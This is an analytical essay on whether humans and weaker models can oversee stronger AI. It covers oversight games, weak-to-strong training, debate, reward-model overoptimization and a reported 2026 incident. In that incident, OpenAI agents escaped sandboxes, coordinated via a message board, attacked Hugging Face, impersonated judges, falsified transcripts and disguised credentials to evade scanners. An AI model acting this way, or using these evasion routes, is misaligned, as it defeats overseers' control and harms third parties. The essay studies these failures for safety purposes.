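|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 per cent | 50 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2 | 5.8 per cent | 58 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| 3 | 3.2 per cent | 56 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| 6 | 0.4 per cent | 44 per cent | 19 per cent |

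When the overseer has no advantage, extra steps only add chances to fail, but when its advantage is large, a chain of steps can do far better than a single step. In the last column, using six steps instead of one raises the chance of success from 1 per cent to 19 per cent, though the chain still fails about four times in five.

The formula treats the steps as independent, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. It also assumes that an overseer who wins one game has made the stronger model trustworthy enough to oversee the next. But after catching one backdoor, somebody would still have to retrain the model and check that the retraining had worked.

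### What the success rates count

Each of the four headline figures is the estimated chance that every step succeeds in the best chain of up to 20 steps. Engels and colleagues calculated them from straight lines fitted to the game results, assuming that skill never levels off. But the weakest and strongest models they tested were only 274 points apart, so no overseer faced an adversary 400 points ahead of it.

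The 51.7 per cent estimate for Debate, the highest of the results, is only 1.7 percentage points better than a single random guess between the two answers. More encouragingly, stronger debaters weren't better at fooling a given judge on 20 questions from a test of common misconceptions. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, stronger judges did little better than weak ones.

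The Backdoor Code estimate is probably too low. In the actual games, even the strongest adversaries didn't beat the weakest overseers much more than half the time. More capable adversaries won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. An overseer that flagged programs at random would catch half of the backdoors, so an overseer with a 10 per cent success rate would be doing much worse than chance. The game also doesn't penalise false alarms, although an overseer that flagged every program would be useless in practice.

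The ordinary Elo formula gives 9.1 per cent at the same gap. It would apply if general ability translated point for point into skill in both roles and neither role had an advantage. The estimates for Wargames and Backdoor Code are close to 9.1 per cent, but this is probably a coincidence, since the fitted lines for these games don't show that point-for-point relationship.

We therefore shouldn't treat any of the four figures as the chance of controlling a real system. The method could still be useful with better data, because researchers who use it have to state how often oversight would fail. Engels and colleagues compare this with the American safety goal for nuclear reactors, which allows less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. They also show that if a company has a 1 per cent chance of failing the same test with each new model, its chance of having avoided failure falls below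 half after 69 models. If the chance of failing each test is 10 per cent, this happens after seven models.

### Strong models trained by weak ones

An overseer's mistakes do less damage if the system it trains doesn't copy them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model could learn the right behaviour from a weak model's flawed labels. The weak model stood in for human overseers, and the strong model for a future system more capable than people.

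"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes experiments in which a weak model was trained on a task and used to label new examples. A strong model was trained on those labels, then compared with the weak model and with a strong model trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak model scored 60 per cent, the strong model with correct labels scored 90, and the strong model with weak labels scored 84, then weak supervision recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80 per cent of the gap.

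Strong models consistently did better than their weak teachers. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80 per cent of the performance gap between the two models. This required an extra term in the training objective that rewarded GPT-4 for making confident predictions. Using models of intermediate strength as intermediate supervisors, as in nested oversight, also improved results.

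Weak supervision of GPT-4 can work because the model already knew a great deal about language from its earlier training. The labels mainly had to show it which task to do, and labels with many mistakes can still do that. But a strong model trained long enough or carefully enough on the same labels may learn the mistakes too. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) notes that strong models sometimes imitated their weak teachers, and that the method struggled on chess puzzles and reward modelling. The reward modelling problem matters most here because developers would like to use weak supervision to teach a system what people want.

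Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and didn't recommend using them in practice. Their comparison also favours the weak overseer in one way. People have written down answers to most of the language tasks, so GPT-4 had probably learned the relevant concepts from human text. If a system discovered things no person knows, it would have no such text to connect a human's labels to its discoveries.

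*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that the gains from having a weak model teach a stronger one depend heavily on the two models knowing different things. A weak teacher can help if it gets right some of what the student gets wrong. This is a reason not to judge an overseer only by how much less capable it is.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

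Another line of research leaves the strong model as it is and tests whether weak judges can assess its answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, and with judges answering the question themselves.

Debate usually beat consultancy when researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports the same finding from two other studies. But this form of consultancy is easy to beat, because a judge who always believes the consultant can't score above 50 per cent. Debate did not consistently beat judges who answered on their own, unless the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't.

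A wider capability gap can hurt consultancy in particular. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. The consultants were wrong half the time by design, so the judges became less accurate as the consultants improved.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much better the judge did when it heard from both the proposer and the critic than when it heard only from the proposer. The gains are in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

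| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74 and 65 per cent | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68 and 59 per cent | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65 and 52 per cent | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63 and 13 per cent | 14.0 |
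| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61 and 29 per cent | 15.7 |

The critic helped even when the gap in problem-solving was wide. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the logic problems but gained as much from the critic as a judge that could solve most of its programming problems. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. Neither condition held for the gpt-oss judge. It did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when it had one, because it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

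Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The evidence covers only five pairs of models, all on tasks with checkable answers, so this is a promising explanation of when debate works but not an established rule.

Human judges may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, but a single consultant didn't help. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, possibly by chance.

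The 16-point gain among human participants is less impressive than it looks. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, and their average score before the debate was below the 50 per cent they would have got by guessing. If the debate had only made them doubt everything they believed, they would have gained nearly nine points. Their final score was only about eight points better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report a gain on related questions that the debate hadn't covered, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

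### How much optimisation a fixed judge withstands

Training a model for too long against a reward model makes its outputs worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can train a model this way before that happens.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model to define the true score, because asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive. The paper trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the large model's comparisons between answers. It then optimised language models against the small reward models. The true score rose and then fell, even while the small reward model's score kept rising.

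They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For best-of-*n* sampling, where the model writes *n* answers and the judge picks one, the gain in true score follows

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

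Here α is how fast the true score improves at first, and β is how quickly the judge's errors begin to outweigh its useful guidance.

For best-of-*n*, the true score is highest when *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. A better judge that halves β to 0.1 doubles both the peak gain, to 2.5, and the distance at which it occurs. Reaching that distance by sampling would take about 200 billion answers. A moderate improvement in the judge can therefore allow much more optimisation, although nobody has tested the formula at anything like that scale. Gao and colleagues worked it out using up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it for up to 60,000.

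Larger reward models withstood more optimisation, as expected, but making the optimised model five times larger hardly changed the distance at which its true score peaked. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post had expected a more capable model to start exploiting a fixed judge sooner. This result is some evidence against that, but it comes from only two model sizes, and a larger model might cover the same distance in fewer training steps.

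The fall in the true score also shows that the judges weren't just imprecise. Suppose a judge's score is the true score plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Answers rated 2 points above the mean would then have true scores 1 point above the mean on average, so picking higher-rated answers would always improve the true score. Since the true score fell instead, optimisation was probably finding answers that the judge overrated for systematic reasons.

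Developers can't avoid the problem just by removing the separate judge. Some methods train a model directly on people's choices between answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing how reinforcement learning breaks down also describes how these methods break down.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of human feedback. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

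√min(log *M*, *K*)

Letting *K* grow beyond about log *M* brings no further gain and risks exploiting the judge's errors. More feedback raises the limit very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the gain by about 40 per cent. Doubling the gain would take a trillion comparisons.

The theory behind this formula assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for a judge that learns general patterns. The formula still fitted experiments well when a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores and the judges had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If it holds more widely, collecting more ratings of the same kind is a poor way to keep up with rapidly increasing optimisation.

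### Training against a critic as well as a judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate could keep a fixed judge reliable for longer. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The researchers had the correct answers but withheld them from the judge.

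When the model trained against the judge alone, it learned to write comments as if they came from the judge. These appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 per cent. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In terms of the toy model of correction, *k* was falling even though the developers had not changed the overseer.

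In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. At its peak, the model solved 74.7 per cent of new problems, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when it trained on correct answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two results. The peak also lasted, which matters more in practice than the two-point gain because developers who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

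The researchers then widened the gap by preventing the judge from reasoning at length. The model exploited this weaker judge faster, but letting the model reply to the critic offset some of the damage. Replies had not helped the normal judge. More debate may therefore be most useful to the weakest overseers, though neither side argued very honestly. The critic invented quotations, and the model responded with accusations and capital letters.

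The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, so the researchers limited the length of its objections. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will normally lead to an exploited judge unless developers add such limits. The capability gap in their experiment was also modest, since the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Their result doesn't show that a fixed judge would keep working against a model that solved problems far beyond the judge's ability.

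### Overseers with the same blind spots

A capable overseer may still be a bad one if it makes the same mistakes as the system. Suppose a system gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong. If one overseer misses 10 per cent of those errors, it approves wrong answers in 1 per cent of all cases. If a second overseer shares most of the system's misconceptions and misses 80 per cent of the errors, it approves wrong answers in 8 per cent of all cases, even though it might score as well as the first on an ordinary test.

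Goel and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, developers could find it harder to get an independent second opinion as their need for one grows.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues put three to seven AI judges on a panel, none of their methods for combining opinions significantly improved accuracy. When the judges on a panel were alike, one in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, while the opposite was true on diverse panels. Combining opinions did help human judges, whose accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent with a weighted vote.

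### Overseers who trust the system too much

People's mistakes may differ from a model's, but people often defer to a model they believe is usually right. Recchia and colleagues told participants that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. Showing them arguments for both answers had no overall benefit, though it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

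As a system improves, it also becomes harder for an overseer to do better than accepting all its answers. Suppose a system chooses between two answers to each question and is right 75 per cent of the time. An overseer improves on it only if she corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. Since there are three right answers for each wrong one, she must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she rejects right ones. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, she must reject wrong answers at more than 99 times the rate for right ones. An overseer who made the weaker system's answers more accurate could therefore make the stronger system's answers less accurate.

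Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model had done better than either alone. They concluded that the participants probably did well partly because they had knowledge that the model lacked. A person could answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answers to the rest, without detecting a mistake in its reasoning. That advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. When the AI outperformed people, combining the two usually produced worse results than the AI alone.

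### Systems that work against their overseers

The adversaries in Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames were ordinary models that the researchers had told to act as adversaries. Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play in Wargames. Engels and colleagues say that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this with many of the models because only the companies that own them can retrain them.

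Kenton and colleagues told their model to give wrong answers in some runs. At first it followed the instruction, and sometimes revealed this by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions usually received higher rewards. This shows that rewards can override a harmful instruction when following it lowers the model's reward. The result doesn't apply to a system with a harmful aim of its own, which could avoid losing reward by answering correctly throughout training.

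The model that impersonated its judge is closer to a real opponent because it learned to deceive from the rewards, without being told to. But it exploited the judge openly, and researchers with the correct answers could easily see this. None of these experiments tests a system that hides its aims or abilities from the people measuring it.

Engels and colleagues use adversaries' win rates in oversight games to estimate how fast the adversaries improve. If a capable model lost some of those games on purpose, the estimate would be too low, and oversight of the next model would look safer than it was.

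## Whether AI developers correct their systems soon enough

Pope expects developers to supervise their systems and intervene, which natural selection didn't do. His argument therefore depends on how quickly a company notices that its own systems are misbehaving and what it does next, and laboratory games can't show either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later investigations established the dates when the agents first misbehaved, when somebody noticed, and when somebody stopped them.

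### How developers train and watch a reasoning agent

An agent here is a language model that can use tools, for example to run code or open files. To train one by reinforcement learning, developers put it in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and give it a task. The model writes its reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and repeats this until it submits an answer or reaches a set limit. A grader, which may be another model or a program that runs tests, then scores the attempt. After many scored attempts, gradient descent makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the successful ones contained.

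A model can take very many steps between corrections even when little time passes, because its parameters stay fixed during each attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt contains 500 actions and 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, and that training updates the model after every 2,000 attempts. The model takes a million actions and writes 200 million tokens between updates. If the attempts run at the same time and each action takes ten seconds, the update comes less than an hour and a half after they start.

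Graders often have little information about how an agent got its answer. A program that tests submitted code can check whether the code works, but not whether the agent wrote it or found it somewhere. Developers can therefore add monitors, which are other models that read an agent's reasoning and actions and flag signs of misbehaviour. A person can then stop the run or repair the task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the reasoning in many of its largest training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but it wasn't monitoring the evaluations that led to the attack.

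An evaluation runs the same agent in the same kind of sandbox to measure what it can do. But nobody updates the model afterwards, so control depends entirely on people, monitors and the sandbox.

### Whether long reasoning restores the two levels

One objection to Pope is that models that reason at length nearly meet his conditions, because they take so many steps between updates. If training uses only a score given at the end of each attempt, it also resembles natural selection, which responds to how many offspring an animal has and not to what the animal learned.

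There are two good replies. The first is that developers can reward or penalise what a model writes while it reasons, whereas natural selection can't pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through genes. The second is that each attempt starts from a network that has already learned a great deal about what people want, and the network keeps that knowledge when the attempt ends. It is also unclear what part of training corresponds to an animal's lifetime. If it is one attempt, the model keeps its values from one lifetime to the next, and if it is the whole training run, developers intervene throughout.

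The first reply works only while people can read the reasoning. English may not be the most efficient medium for solving hard problems, so training could push models towards a shorthand that nobody else understands, or developers could let them reason in numbers instead of words. Penalising bad reasoning is also risky, because a model might learn to leave out the incriminating parts and still behave as before.

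### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he replaces it with Ev, the fictional designer who chose the human brain's learning method and drives, much as programmers might for a future AI system. Ev tested humans in ancient Africa and then left. Nobody corrected anything for 100,000 years, and when she returned, humans were using contraceptives.

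Byrnes argues that humans changed so much in Ev's absence because they could, without help, come up with ideas, keep the ones that made sense, and build on them. Their brains stayed about the same, but each round gave them options that Ev had never tested. As in Yudkowsky's argument, feedback from the world corrected their false beliefs but not the drives that had stopped serving Ev's purpose.

AI developers have tools that Ev didn't use. For example, they can test a system in a sandbox before release and spot-check it while it is running. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could help at either stage.

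Byrnes favours testing before release but doubts that it can justify much confidence, because a system that keeps learning will come across ideas and options that nobody could have put in the tests. He is radically uncertain about what future humanity will be like, even though he has seen a lot of human behaviour and can examine his own mind. Developers can't avoid the problem by keeping the system away from anything new, because an AI chief executive would be useless if it couldn't work things out in unfamiliar fields.

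He thinks supervision in real time is more promising, because people can easily watch more closely than Ev did, but he doubts that it will last. People now supply much of the judgement when they work with AI, so they are present when something new comes up. He expects that developers will eventually build systems that can run the whole loop alone. He also sees a circularity in plans to automate alignment research. An AI tool might make researchers 50 per cent faster without being very dangerous, but he thinks a system that made them ten times faster would have to run the loop by itself, and the research is supposed to make that kind of system safe.

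The optimists' answer, which Byrnes attributes to Pope and to the researcher Beren Millidge, is that people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a plague can still be firmly against making one. A system that had learned such preferences could apply them to things nobody had invented yet, and ask when it was unsure. The July attack is awkward for this view because the agents could tell what people wanted but didn't reliably act on it. OpenAI quotes agents that wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and then went ahead.

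### Optimisation slack

Ev's absence and long reasoning both give an inner learning process room to manoeuvre before the outer process corrects it. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) calls this room optimisation slack and describes it as a gap in time, information and causation between learning and feedback. Evolution left an enormous amount of slack. A model that gets a human rating for every answer has very little, while a system that chooses its own training data could have a lot.

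The essay suggests measuring slack by counting the reasoning steps between rewards. It also proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their alignment holds up in a new situation. The experiment would be useful, but counting steps would miss part of the problem. Even if training updates a model every hour, the grader may have little information about the model's behaviour if it checks only whether the code works.

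A commenter objected that the two sides don't disagree about slack. Pope's side would concede if there were lots of slack, but doesn't believe there is. Yudkowsky and Soares's side wouldn't concede even if there were little slack, because its concern is whether people can and will do anything about it. The commenter still thought the term could help people avoid misunderstanding each other. The events at OpenAI support the objection, because people there had several early chances to intervene.

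### From the first note to the shutdown

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to May 2026. Many agents in training had no internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal store. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, and agents came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet, partly with information from the board. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

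On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity that responders traced to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether models can break into software. They found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the flaws it had found. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board and found another way onto the internet.

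The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 19 July another alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure. While investigating, it found evidence on 20 July that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

| Problem | Response | Delay | Result |
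|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a message board, 12 May | An internal team notices, about 26 May | About two weeks | Agents keep using the board |
| Agents take over the software store, 26 June | An alarm sounds on 27 June, but staff let the run continue | One day | The store fails a week later |
| The store fails, 4 July | OpenAI takes it offline, 5 July | One day | Agents have a new board by 8 July |
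| Agents break into Hugging Face, from 11 July | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation, 19 July | Eight days | The attack is already over |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | It shuts down the research models by 23 July, and one it had missed on 29 July | Three to nine days | The models stop running |

The response to the June alarm is the hardest part of this record to reconcile with Pope's optimism. The tool worked, and people investigated, roughly understood what was happening and had the power to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that the leaders handling its response in early July didn't know about the board or realise how significant the agents' communication was. A correction interval therefore has to include the time people take to understand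 a warning, pass it on and decide what to do.

Agents can do a great deal in that time. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents sent an average of nearly ten messages or files a minute, so if someone had spent half an hour considering one, the agents would have sent almost 300 more in the meantime.

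### Training that rewarded misbehaviour

The attack happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI traces some of the agents' habits to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original into its answer, and it earned a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward.

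Correction was frequent in these cases, but it strengthened the misbehaviour. In the toy model of correction, this makes *k* negative, so correcting more often increases the departure. Pope is right that developers choose the rewards, but those rewards can still reinforce the wrong behaviour.

Broken tasks are especially likely to reward cheating, because if a task has no legitimate solution, only attempts that cheat can succeed. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks but can't easily find them all at the scale of its training. Broken tasks also mattered in the evaluation. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

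After the attack, OpenAI used its monitors to review the reasoning from past training. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication had stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

These are OpenAI's own findings, and METR's investigation didn't cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's remedies. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

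OpenAI and METR also emphasise different motives for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they had found a way to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents believed the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. Both organisations say that OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. The agents were pursuing a mistaken idea of what would earn the score, rather than the score itself or the task people had set.

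### A message board as culture

Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which allowed learning to outlast the person who did it. The message board did something similar for the agents. An agent's discoveries during an evaluation are normally lost when the attempt ends. The board let other agents use them, including agents that OpenAI launched days later. METR found that agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, although their parameters never changed.

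The agents also developed customs, such as dividing up the work and using words like HOLD and VETO to coordinate it. One agent became an organiser, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents reduced their own chance of a good score by running risky experiments for the group, much as people adopt customs that leave them with fewer children.

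Agents also spread goals through the board. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

The July board is only partly comparable to human culture. It lasted days rather than millennia, and it gave agents information and access without making the underlying models more capable. Some agents also read the board, wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. But the board weakens Pope's claim that AI development doesn't waste a large amount of learning that a new channel could pass on. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its evaluations, and without the board nearly everything they learned would have been lost.

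### Where supervision worked

OpenAI did better in a case where it was monitoring the model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal release of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark said to post results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them there. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past an automated scanner.

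OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that checks the whole session rather than each action separately. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later reported seeing no serious circumvention.

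This is the process Pope has in mind, in which developers notice a failure while it is still small and fix it. But the evidence is limited, and OpenAI defines "minor" broadly. One missed action was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. Pausing access also couldn't undo the GitHub post. OpenAI removed it quickly, but people had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

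OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It had run the evaluations that led to the attack without the protections customers get, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that adding the standard instructions and software from its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied in July, there would have been about seven attackers instead of 700. Seven might still have caused serious damage, but they would have had far fewer discoveries to share.

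OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is easier to detect an incident after studying it. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one in June.

Monitors need accurate records as well. METR found that agents trying to fool the scorer had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, and that the agents discussed the deception openly in their reasoning. A model that kept such plans out of its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

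### New deadlines and paused training

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags worrying activity. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff needed a reason to stop the run. The new rule might well have prevented the attack.

A response within an hour would be much faster than the three weeks between the June alarm and the decision to stop the evaluation. But the long-running model took only an hour to get out of its sandbox, so people may still be too slow. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* says the company has added a monitoring system that runs at every token a model produces.

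OpenAI slowed its training too. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned run on hold, and the run was still on hold on 26 August. The reasons included early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, some Astra training and evaluations met the new standards, but many workloads had to wait for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems.

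AI developers can pause their systems, an advantage over natural selection, which could never pause human culture to catch up with it. But a pause helps only if it comes early enough and developers use the time to fix the rewards, the sandbox or the monitoring. OpenAI's pause came after the agents had attacked another company.

Other developers face similar risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without explanation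 and redact their own information, so the report may understate the problems.

OpenAI had launched the July agents itself, so they weren't a rogue deployment in the full sense. But they were coordinating without its permission, and agents set up a message board again within about a day of the evaluations restarting.

### Oversight when AI does the research

AI companies increasingly use their systems to develop new ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight such research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means both understanding the research and exercising informed control over it, so being able to cancel an experiment without understanding it is not enough.

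Automation could widen the gap by producing more experiments and code for people to check, some of which may be harder to understand. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves. But automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave extensive records, and companies can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees wouldn't accept. Agents can also do some of the checking, or take over routine work so that people have more time to check.

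Suppose ten researchers work a total of 400 hours a week, run 40 experiments and spend two hours checking each one. If agents increase the number of experiments to 400, equally careful checking would take 800 hours, twice the team's total. An AI reviewer could cut this back to 80 hours by approving nine experiments in ten without human help. But if one experiment in 20 contains a serious error and the reviewer misses a fifth of these, four serious errors will get through every week without a person checking them.

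METR had this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Chan and colleagues also point out that a company may be able to oversee its systems but not do so, because of cost or negligence. OpenAI had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning, but didn't run them on the evaluations that led to the attack.

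They recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do and how often those systems subvert controls. They also recommend rechecking past work to count the errors that human review missed, which takes the most effort but directly tests whether supervision is working. OpenAI carried out a large review of this kind only after the attack, when it examined millions of attempts from its models' training and evaluations.
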